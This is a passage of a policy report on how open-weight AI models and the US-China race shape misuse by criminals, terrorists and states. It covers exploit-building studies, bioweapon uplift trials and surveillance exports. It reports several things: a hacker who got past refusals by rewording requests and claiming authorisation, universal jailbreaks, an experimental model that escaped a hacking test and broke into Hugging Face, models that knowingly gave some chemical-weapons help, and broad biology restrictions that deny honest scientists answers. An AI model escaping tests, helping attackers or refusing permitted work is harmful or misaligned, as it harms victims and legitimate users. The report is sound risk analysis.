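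The developer's budget matters as much as how fast costs fall. If they fall threefold a year, a company or state outside the agreement with $250 million to spend would wait only about eight months, and one with $500 million wouldn't have to wait. The Gulf states' investments make such a developer more likely, though it would also need enough engineers. Some governments with the money might prefer to join the agreement, and others might use the model themselves without publishing its weights.

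The agreement could also slow the fall in costs. American and Chinese laboratories produce much of the research that makes training cheaper, and outside developers could no longer train their models on the answers of more capable American or Chinese models. But if the two countries limited only what they released, their research would continue, and someone might steal the weights of unreleased models. The estimate of about two years assumes an agreement that works reasonably well, and neither government has accepted one.

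### Errors to avoid when assigning the spread to the race

The most common mistake is to count every download of a Chinese model as caused by the race. Qwen's hundreds of millions of downloads measure its popularity, and many of those users would have chosen another free model if Alibaba had never published it. It is also a mistake to treat commercial releases as harmless. A model that Moonshot released for profit is just as useful to a criminal as one that Beijing requested, even though ending the rivalry would not have prevented its release.

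Adding the two estimates would count the Chinese releases twice, because both include them. Subtracting Epoch AI's average lag of four months from Ergo's six would not give a valid contribution of two months, because the figures come from different indexes and both lags would have to come from the same test.

Treating a delay as prevention can make either estimate too reassuring. The June order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for less than three weeks. On 4 November, 145 days after the order, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score than Fable 5. That score doesn't show that K3.1 Pro was as good at hacking, the ability that had worried Washington. But the order could not restrict what a Chinese company published. A longer delay, even two years, would reduce harm only if defenders used the time to fix weaknesses, or if attackers missed opportunities that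 did not come again.

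## Judging misuse by non-state actors in cyberattacks

The benefit of extra time for defenders is easiest to judge in computer crime. Once a software company publishes a fix for a flaw, attackers can study the fix to learn how to attack everyone who hasn't installed it yet. Building an attack this way used to take experts weeks, but an open-weight model can now do it in a day or two. The criminals who gain most are those who already know how to find victims and make money from them but could not write such attacks themselves.

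### What a test score leaves out

Most hacking tests measure whether a model can find a flaw in a program or write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw. A real attacker also has to choose targets, deliver the exploit, avoid detection and turn the access into money. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, argues that writing the exploit was the hardest technical step to speed up because experts were scarce.

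Saxe thinks, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, because specialists already sell access to networks, payment services and hacking tools. On this view, a model that only writes exploits mainly lowers the price of something criminals could already buy. An agent that runs privately and helps with every stage of an attack would change much more.

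Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, says much of the danger comes from the "harness", the software that lets a model run code and use files. A test score therefore reflects the testers' harness as well as the model, and a novice who downloads only the weights may get much less out of the model than the testers did.

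Criminals also need servers and ways to spread their software, and police can target these whatever AI model the criminals use. Uren's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes how Operation Endgame, a multinational police campaign, took down 106 servers and domains behind one criminal network. Such networks often come back. Bumblebee, a service for delivering malicious software, returned within five months of its disruption in May 2024. But rebuilding takes time and effort, and a better model saves criminals only part of it.

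### The Firefox study

Epoch AI ran a realistic test of what an attacker with limited resources could do with an open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Z.ai's GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, adds security fixes to its public source code before it ships them to users. According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), Mozilla presents these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws.

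For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the information public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then let it work without help for up to 48 hours. The model had to recognise which changes were security fixes, work out the flaws behind them and build a web page that would steal a file from the computer of anyone who opened it.

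GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Against the most recent versions, the published fixes were not enough, because the browser's other protections still kept the model from reading the file. It got past them with a second, unpublished flaw, which it found again in every attempt. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October.

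Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing once the team had built a realistic offline test environment and tried out its methods. In total, the team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox. A criminal starting from nothing would therefore pay more than $1,000 for the first exploit and would need some of the researchers' skill. But one skilled person could share a working set-up with many others, just as people already share models with their safeguards removed.

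Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal draws 5,000 vulnerable Firefox users to such a page. A $1,000 exploit would then cost 20 cents per victim, probably much less than it costs to attract the visitors and profit from their passwords. Firefox now ships updates every week, so a new exploit for each update would cost about $52,000 a year. An established gang could afford that if the model kept producing working exploits.

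It might not, because closing the second flaw should make the next attacks on Firefox harder. The same team spent about $100,000 on similar attacks against Google's Chrome, and none succeeded. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might work. They also don't claim to know whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

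### How fast defenders patch

Anthropic had already shown that a closed model could do similar work. Xiao and colleagues gave 18 Firefox fixes to Claude Mythos Preview, which built eight working exploits. It finished the first in just under an hour, 18 days before the repaired version came out. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 fixes for Windows, whose source code is private, at about $2,000 each. Claude Opus 4.8 built two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. The Firefox test was easier than Epoch AI's because the models attacked one component of the browser instead of the whole program.

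Most defenders can't install fixes that quickly. The Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study were released a median of 19 days after their code became public. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which the study describes as relatively fast, typically takes seven days to offer a Windows fix to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Businesses often take many weeks or months. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that staff have to check that a fix won't crash their systems, and that many fixes require downtime. Most cyberattacks use known flaws that companies haven't yet fixed.

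Attackers also used to be slow to exploit newly disclosed flaws. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, exploited a flaw 59 days after Microsoft had published a fix. In 2020 the security company Mandiant studied 25 such flaws and found that 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit. Digital Today reports that attackers took 20 hours after disclosure in one recent case and less than 10 in another, though speed alone doesn't prove they used AI.

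Suppose that attackers once needed 30 days to turn a fix into an attack and now need one. How much this hurts a computer's owner depends on how soon the owner installs the fix:

| Owner installs the fix after | Days exposed when attackers need 30 days | Days exposed when attackers need 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0 | 10 |
| 60 days | 30 | 59 |
| 365 days | 335 | 364 |

Owners who wait a year to install a fix are still the easiest victims, but they were already exposed for most of that time. The biggest change is for fairly careful owners, who used to install a fix before any attack existed and are now exposed for ten days after each fix is released.

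Cheaper exploits threaten devices that are slow to be patched more than others. Few experts would have spent weeks attacking an obscure hospital device, but the attack may be worth $1,000 of computing. Medical devices, industrial control systems and internet-connected appliances often have to wait for scheduled maintenance or for the manufacturer to supply new software. Epoch AI's researchers are especially worried about routers and phones, where updates can take weeks or months. An industry comment in SecureWorld's *Alert* adds old security cameras, door controls and heating systems, which many owners have lost track of and seldom update.

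These delays also help estimate the effect of any extra time the race gives attackers. If Chinese releases give third parties a capability three months sooner, criminals can use it against about 12 more weekly versions of Firefox. If a quarter of that effect is due to the rivalry between the governments, the rivalry accounts for three of those versions. If an agreement would have delayed the capability by two years, then without it criminals can attack about 100 more versions. The true figures depend on whether American or French open models could carry out the same attacks, which can't be determined from general test scores.

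### Do refusals stop criminals?

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested the older GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7, which was only a few months ahead of GLM-5.2 in ability, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concludes that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

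GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, which means tricking an AI agent into following a stranger's instructions. CAISI never managed to hijack it with publicly available attacks. This resistance protects the model's users, but it doesn't stop them from using the model to attack other people's computers.

Refusals also matter less if an attacker can easily get round them. Uren describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. His instructions were often vague, and Claude worked out the technical details. He presented the attacks as authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time he reworded the request, stressed that he had permission and carried on.

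The safeguards on some newer closed models may be harder to bypass. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that got past GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on protected Claude models, although Anthropic was testing its own product. But researchers at Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These jailbreaks get around a model's refusals on almost any subject.

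Baptista and Chen report in Reuters that Z.ai added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Epoch AI's team still triggered no safeguards when it used the model to attack Firefox, either on Z.ai's own service or on any other provider's. The team had described its work as a security exercise, as did the hacker with 14 victims. Uren argues that no one can reliably distinguish criminal hacking from legitimate testing without knowing the user's intent.

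For a criminal with a plausible story, the main advantage of open weights may therefore be privacy. If he runs them on his own hardware, no developer keeps records that could later help the police.

### What criminals have done so far

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG)'s *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a new phase in November 2025, when attackers who had mostly used AI to save time began using malicious software that relies on AI to alter its behaviour while it runs. By May 2026 GTIG was describing "industrial-scale" use. Larsen (2026), in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle*, adds that his Google team had identified the first criminal group to use an AI-assisted zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The team believes AI helped develop the exploit, but doesn't present this as certain. In November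 GTIG reported that attackers were increasingly setting up groups of autonomous AI agents.

Anthropic studied people and groups that used its models for cyber operations. It rated 33 per cent of them as medium or high risk in the first half of the study and 56 per cent in the second, less than a year later. The growth was mostly in serious activities, such as stealing passwords and moving through a victim's network. Anthropic also found that attackers no longer need the highest technical skill to carry out every stage of an attack. But it devised the risk scores itself. It could also count only the misuse it detected, so some of the increase could come from better detection of serious cases.

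Government agencies have mostly issued warnings. In June 2026, the cyber-security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. They were judging where threats are heading rather than counting crimes.

There is much less evidence about criminals' use of open models. Nine days after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a GuidePoint Security consultant who said hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy the model was to jailbreak. Some had got it to explain how to bypass its own restrictions. This shows that criminals were interested in the model, but not that they had used it in an attack. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports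 that state-linked Chinese hackers also use DeepSeek's models.

#### Why misuse of open models is harder to see

Anthropic and OpenAI can catch people misusing their closed models, but, as AISI notes, nobody can monitor every copy of an open one. The public record will therefore make closed models look more dangerous, relative to open ones, than they are.

The bias could reverse the comparison. Suppose developers of closed models detect half the criminal groups using them, while investigators find one in 50 groups using open-weight models. If the record showed 100 groups using closed models and 10 using open ones, the true numbers would be 200 and 500.

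But the bias does not prove that much hidden crime exists. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, a criminal service advertised as running its own independent model, actually relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Its customers would presumably have valued independence, so this reliance suggests that commercial models were better or easier to use at the time. The report predates GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so it is a poor guide to what criminals choose now.

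Evidence from victims and from the computers attackers use is less biased. The security firm OALABS identified the hacker with 14 victims by examining his working files on a computer he had taken over, where he had also edited his CV. The firm could have found those files whichever model he had used. Investigators who have only the traces of a break-in may be unable to tell whether the attacker used a model, or which one.

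### The case that open models help defenders

Many defenders need a model they can run privately. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points to organisations whose code, system logs and reports of unfixed flaws can't easily leave their own networks. A small company that can't get into a restricted programme such as Project Glasswing can still download GLM-5.3. Foerster says academics who study attacks find it much harder to get special access to closed models than researchers who work on defence do.

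Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more.

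Open models also help people find flaws before criminals do. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai has listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. GLM-5.3 seems relatively better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It matched the best closed models on a test of finding flaws, but in a six-hour test of building attacks it completed 130 tasks and Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 247. An attacker has to find a flaw and exploit it, while a defender can repair it without knowing how to exploit it. Still, GLM-5.3 built attacks that defeated six versions of Firefox.

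A longer-term hope is that organisations will stop depending on software companies for fixes. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible "self-healing network", in which an organisation's own AI agents find flaws in the software it runs and write the patches. Agents could do more of this work than most organisations could afford to hire people to do, and open weights would let organisations do it without sending sensitive data to anyone else.

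Papadatos calls Delangue's argument overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The Firefox study points to a further problem, since attackers can learn where a flaw was from its public fix. If open models help defenders find thousands more flaws, people who install updates promptly become safer, but those who don't may become less safe because attackers have more fixes to learn from. Software makers can reduce this harm by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Epoch AI's researchers recommend, or by moving to programming languages that prevent whole classes of flaw, though neither measure repairs old devices whose owners never update them.

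On present evidence, open models probably help capable defenders at least as much as attackers, particularly defenders who control their own software and can update it within days. Attackers probably gain more against hospitals, small factories and households with old routers. A single judgement about whether open models favour attack or defence would miss this difference.

### Who gains most

Mid-skilled criminals probably gain the most. A ransomware gang may know how to choose victims, negotiate and collect payment, but have nobody who can write new exploits. GLM-5.3 can supply that skill for about the price of a laptop, and the gang knows enough to set up the model and can afford to rent the hardware.

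Expert hackers could already write exploits, so they gain mainly speed. Uren reports that open models are helping them work faster and find more flaws. They can therefore attack more targets, even if each attack is no more sophisticated than before.

Beginners have gained a lot from AI, but less from open weights. The hacker who broke into 14 companies showed little skill and succeeded with closed models, which were easier to set up than a server running GLM-5.3. Open weights will matter more to people like him if closed models become harder to fool. Uren thinks the hacker could already have automated his attacks to the same degree with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer.

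Criminals who trick people into sending money gain little from better hacking skills, because they need convincing messages more than exploits, and much older models can write such messages. Terrorists who want to cause physical damage probably gain less from these skills than ransomware gangs do, because breaking into a power company's network isn't enough to control its machinery. That also takes knowledge of the particular plant and its safety systems. A model that could supply this knowledge would help them much more, because industrial equipment is among the slowest to receive security fixes.

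## Judging misuse by non-state actors in biological and chemical weapons

Very few groups have tried to kill large numbers of people with a biological or chemical weapon, so there are far fewer cases to study than there are of cyberattacks, which happen every day and which investigators can count and track over time. The best-known group is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Although it had money, trained scientists and a strong wish to kill, its attempts at biological weapons failed.

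A single successful attack could still do more harm than years of ransomware, especially if it started a disease that spreads from person to person. Mozilla can send a repaired browser to millions of people within a week, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to each person.

Attempts are also too rare to provide much data. Suppose AI doubled the expected number of successful attacks from 0.02 to 0.04 a year. The chance of seeing none in ten years would fall only from 82 to 67 per cent, so a decade without a successful attack would hardly help to show whether AI had raised the risk. AI developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Calling an attack credible falls well short of calling it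 likely, and most of the evidence on likelihood comes from trials and tests that measure single steps towards a weapon.

### Trials with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which the research group Active Site ran in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate, without dangerous material, the work of rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence.

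Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) finished the three core tasks, and so did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The people with models got further on average. More of them than of the other group completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

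Hong and colleagues calculate that so few people finished that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The result is still evidence against the larger effects that many people expected. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group would finish. METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped to run the trial, reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

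Models help much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. That comparison favored the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which means many of the novices could have gotten more out of the models.

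Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect on planning. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 per cent of the other group did. That would still be a large gain, but a person who has written good instructions may be unable to carry them out. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, though it has published much less detail about those studies than Active Site has about its trial.

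### Expert-level tests and stricter safeguards

By 2026 the best models had outscored specialists on many written tests. In April the biosecurity research group SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, on 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. The model answered 52 per cent correctly and beat every virologist who had taken the test. SecureBio also found that it usually gave only general answers to dangerous questions. The group thinks such answers are of limited help to novices but might still let an experienced scientist choose a better line of research.

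Written questions are tidier than laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) warns that tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss the failed experiments and conflicting observations that scientists deal with every day. The Active Site trial shows how misleading test scores can be. Its models already beat specialists on some of these tests but hardly changed how many novices finished.

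Developers have tightened their safeguards without waiting for proof that their models give dangerous help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, calling this a precaution prompted by the model's improving results. Its trials with novices contributed to the decision, but Zhang and colleagues point out that such trials had often included only eight to ten people.

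Anthropic later said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models, including Opus 4, were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It had therefore aimed the safeguards mainly at novices who might recreate a known weapon. It considers its current models capable of helping with much more complex work. KEYT reports that Claude Fable 5 now restricts a wide range of biology questions that could serve medicine or weapons. This also denies honest scientists some useful answers.

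Better safeguards have made some closed models harder to misuse. AISI's expert testers got round the protections against biological misuse in two leading models, taking ten minutes for the first and more than seven hours for the second, which was released six months later.

The public evidence on chemical weapons is thinner. AISI finds that models have outperformed PhD-level chemists on its written questions. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where they operated a computer. That help doesn't show that a group could make a weapon it couldn't make before. Chemical agents don't reproduce, so the harm depends on how much a group can make and spread.

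### What the evidence covers for open-weight models

Most of these results concern closed models, while the race affects third parties mainly through open ones. OpenAI ran the best-known test of an open model on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of a skilled, well-funded attacker. They gave the model web access and trained it further on tasks related to creating biological threats, to make it as dangerous as they could. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, which the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

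OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored about as well on most of the company's biology tests. Any such argument from marginal risk gets easier to make with every release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that one company can freely publish a model that another would judge too dangerous to release.

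The 2025 result is now mostly out of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, beat GPT-5.5 on all four tests that Amazon published in December 2026. It may therefore be about as good at biology as the model that outscored SecureBio's virologists. But none of the four was a biology test, and the earlier Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking than in general ability, so general scores can't establish how good K3.1 Pro is at biology.

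Later tests of open models show more about whether they will help than about how much they could help. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its biology tasks. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 open and closed models on questions they should refuse. The most cautious refused almost all of the questions, the least cautious refused under a tenth, and no open-weight model came close to the most cautious.

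| Study | Models tested | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Closed | Novices' success in a laboratory |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly closed | Novices' accuracy on a computer |
| AISI, planning study | Leading models, not named | Novices' written instructions |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | Closed | The model's own knowledge |
| Wallace and colleagues | Open (gpt-oss) | Ability after training for misuse |
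| SecureBio, 52 models | Open and closed | Refusals only |

Laboratory trials are also too slow to guide open releases. Active Site published its results almost eight months after its first session, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Open models are two to eight months behind closed ones, so anyone may be able to download a similar model by the time the results of a closed model's trial are published. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if a trial reveals a problem. It accepts that this works only when a company can reverse a release, which is impossible once the weights are published.

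### Laboratory skill, materials and intent

Sceptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a terrorist with a helpful model would still lack practical skill, materials and equipment. The Active Site trial supports this view. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, the right supplies, legal permission and pay, yet about 19 in 20 failed to finish the core tasks. A terrorist group would have to acquire the laboratory and supplies in secret, and would also have to combine the steps, which the participants never had to do. Many scientists think existing protections are adequate, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*. The same article describes a drug-discovery program that, run in reverse, proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, but nobody had to make them, which is the step sceptics consider hard.

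A newer analysis weakens the argument about skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reexamined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill wasn't the only reason people failed. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. A new trial with those models might find a larger effect, although correct advice still doesn't teach someone to handle cells without contaminating them.

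A group can also get practical skill from people. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* argues that people gain hands-on knowledge in war zones that a downloaded model can't provide. It cites Mexican drug cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Flying a drone is much easier to learn than virology, so this example is better evidence of how fast armed groups adopt a proven weapon than of biological risk.

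The more serious reply is that novices may be the wrong people to study. A trained scientist already has the skill, and perhaps the laboratory, and lacks only some specialised knowledge or time. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let experts test far more designs than before, and can help remove the safeguards from specialised biological models whose weights are public. METR says trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run, and that researchers should start designing them now. For now, there is least evidence from real laboratories about experts, the group that could gain the most.

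Intent is the hardest of the three limits to measure. Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases of researchers who used Claude for advanced biology with possible military uses, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The researchers had hidden the purpose of their work and got around the company's regional restrictions. But Anthropic was uncertain about their aims, as The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* explains, and such research can lead to vaccines. The cases fit the concern about experts better than the concern about novices, but they don't establish that anyone wanted to build a weapon.

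Materials and intent seem to be stronger limits than skill because a better model does less to change them, though neither is fixed. A model that made biological weapons look feasible might lead a group that had dismissed them as impossible to try to get them, so it could increase the number of attempts as well as their chance of success.

### Estimating the added risk

A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see:

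added successful attacks per year = number of willing groups × rise in each group's yearly chance of success

With 20 willing groups and a rise of 0.1 percentage points, the result is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one extra attack every 50 years. If the race brings the capability forward by three months, it adds 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 attacks over that period, a chance of about 1 in 200. These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured either of them, and reasonable people could choose very different ones:

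| Willing groups | Rise in yearly chance | Added attacks per year | Added by 3 months' earlier arrival | Added by 2 years' earlier arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 points | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.1 points | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.5 points | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 250, while lengthening the lag from three months to two years multiplies the result by eight. A better estimate of the rise in success would therefore help more in judging whether the race matters here than a more precise measurement of the lag.

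All Chinese open releases together contribute roughly three months. If the rivalry between the governments accounts for only three weeks of that, the figure in the middle row falls to about 0.001. If American chip controls delay open models overall, the rivalry lowers the risk. The two-year column is closer to a comparison with a world in which Washington and Beijing had agreed limits.

The trial evidence helps to check the rise of 0.1 points. If a model makes a group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, a rise of that size means the group's yearly chance was 0.25 per cent without the model, which seems high for most groups. With a starting chance of 0.01 per cent, the rise would be 0.004 points, and 20 groups would add only 0.0008 attacks a year. The multiplier could be larger if a model helped at each of several stages and the gains compounded, but the trial showed no sign of this. Its estimate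 for finishing all three core tasks was 1.32, slightly less than for a typical single task. The multiplier is unknown for experts, and for novices using 2026 models.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* uses a fuller version, in which expected harm is the rate of attempts times their chance of success times their severity. Severity can outweigh the other two factors. An added 0.005 attacks means half an expected death if each attack kills 100 people, and 5,000 if each kills a million. A chemical attack would probably kill closer to 100. Killing a million requires a disease that spreads widely, which is presumably also much harder to produce, so multiplying the middle row by a million deaths would exaggerate the risk.

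### When earlier arrival does lasting damage

Whether three months matter in the long run depends on what ends the danger. Suppose that, in the middle row, better vaccines, disease monitoring and other defences eventually cut the added risk by 80 per cent, from 0.02 to 0.004 a year.

If those defences arrive on a fixed date, a capability that comes three months sooner adds three months at the full rate, or 0.005 attacks. If governments start building defences only when the capability appears, and take just as long in either case, the defences also arrive three months sooner and the dangerous period stays the same length. By any later date, the world has had three extra months at the reduced rate, which adds only 0.001 attacks.

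Forecasts made before the current AI models are consistent with a dangerous period that eventually ends. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), specialists expected the yearly risk of a catastrophic engineered pandemic to be nearly twice as high from 2030 to 2050 as before 2030, then to decline. The forecasts covered engineered pandemics of every origin, including state programmes, so the figures don't isolate the risk from terrorists using AI. If the decline comes from medical progress that would happen anyway, a capability that arrives early lengthens the dangerous period.

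The damage is greatest when the extra months of access come just before a major defence is ready, or when they allow something that later defences can't undo. A group that starts work in those months keeps the skills it gains, and a first success could encourage imitators for years. A head start matters less if the group needs several years to build a weapon, because by then it would have had the model anyway.

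Closed and open models probably differ here. A company that runs a closed model can tighten its safeguards when a new danger appears, as Anthropic did, so some protection arrives with the capability. Once weights are public, the remaining defences are vaccines, disease monitoring and control of materials. These depend on budgets and construction schedules, which a new model release does little to speed up. If the other inputs are right, the harm from earlier arrival of open-weight models is therefore likely to be closer to 0.005 than to 0.001.

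## Judging use by smaller states

A state can run laboratories openly, hire trained staff, buy thousands of chips and pass laws that make its own surveillance legal. It therefore needs AI less than a terrorist group or criminal gang does, but can use it on a much larger scale. It also has cities, ports and trade that other countries can threaten, which gives it reasons for restraint that a small hidden group doesn't have.

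That threat works only if the victim can tell who attacked. *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), a study by the threat intelligence vendor Recorded Future, warns that AI-written code can hide the working hours, language and coding habits that investigators use to identify state hackers.

### Partners, non-aligned buyers and sanctioned states

| Type of state | How it gets advanced AI | What suppliers can still withhold |
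|---|---|---|
| Partner, such as the UAE or Qatar | Buys chips and services openly | New chips, support and rented capacity |
| Non-aligned, such as Brazil or Indonesia | Buys from American and Chinese companies, and downloads models | The same, though the other side may replace part of it |
| Sanctioned, such as Iran or North Korea | Downloads models, buys through front companies and hides its identity to use foreign services | Little, apart from closing accounts they discover |

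The table describes states' access to AI and doesn't show how they use it. A partner can persecute people with equipment it bought legally, and a sanctioned state can use a downloaded model to run a hospital. Russia also counts as a third party here, although its armed forces are large.

### Surveillance and repression

The most detailed study of the trade in AI surveillance, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), covers facial recognition, which spread well before chatbots did. It uses company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 export deals between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies were the sellers in 250 deals and American companies in 215.

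China exports a great deal of technology of every kind, so a count of deals says little about surveillance in particular. The researchers therefore compared these deals with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. Their basic model was:

trade = β₀ + β₁(China) + β₂(AI) + β₃(China × AI) + controls

Here "trade" is 1 if one country sold a given technology to another and 0 if it didn't. β₃ measures how much more likely China was to sell surveillance AI than one would expect from its other exports and from other countries' AI exports. The estimate was 0.474, or about 47 percentage points.

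In a similar calculation, autocracies and weak democracies were 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy China's surveillance AI, relative to its other advanced exports. The standard error was about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 2 to 42. American exports showed no such difference. Chinese aid didn't explain the pattern, which also appeared in deals made before American companies began to restrict their sales in 2018.

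Timing is the best evidence of motive. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. The researchers found no such rise in the years just before the unrest, in purchases from the United States, or among mature democracies. But their measure of unrest is very broad, covering demands and expressions of disapproval as well as riots.

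Whether the technology keeps governments in power is much less certain. Of the 21 countries that bought more Chinese AI than average during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. If those six changes had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, the high-buying group would have had one or none of them about 11 per cent of the time. Elections also became less fair in the countries that bought most during unrest, but Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten control. Purchases from the United States during unrest were associated with a similar decline, although that estimate is less precise.

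Most of this trade can be explained without the US–China race. The same researchers had found earlier that Chinese firms became more likely to export after winning police contracts at home, which gave them government data to train on. Even in the commercial case, Beijing would probably have wanted to watch its own citizens, and the firms would still have wanted foreign customers. The race may have added subsidies, since leadership in AI is a stated national goal.

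#### What language models add

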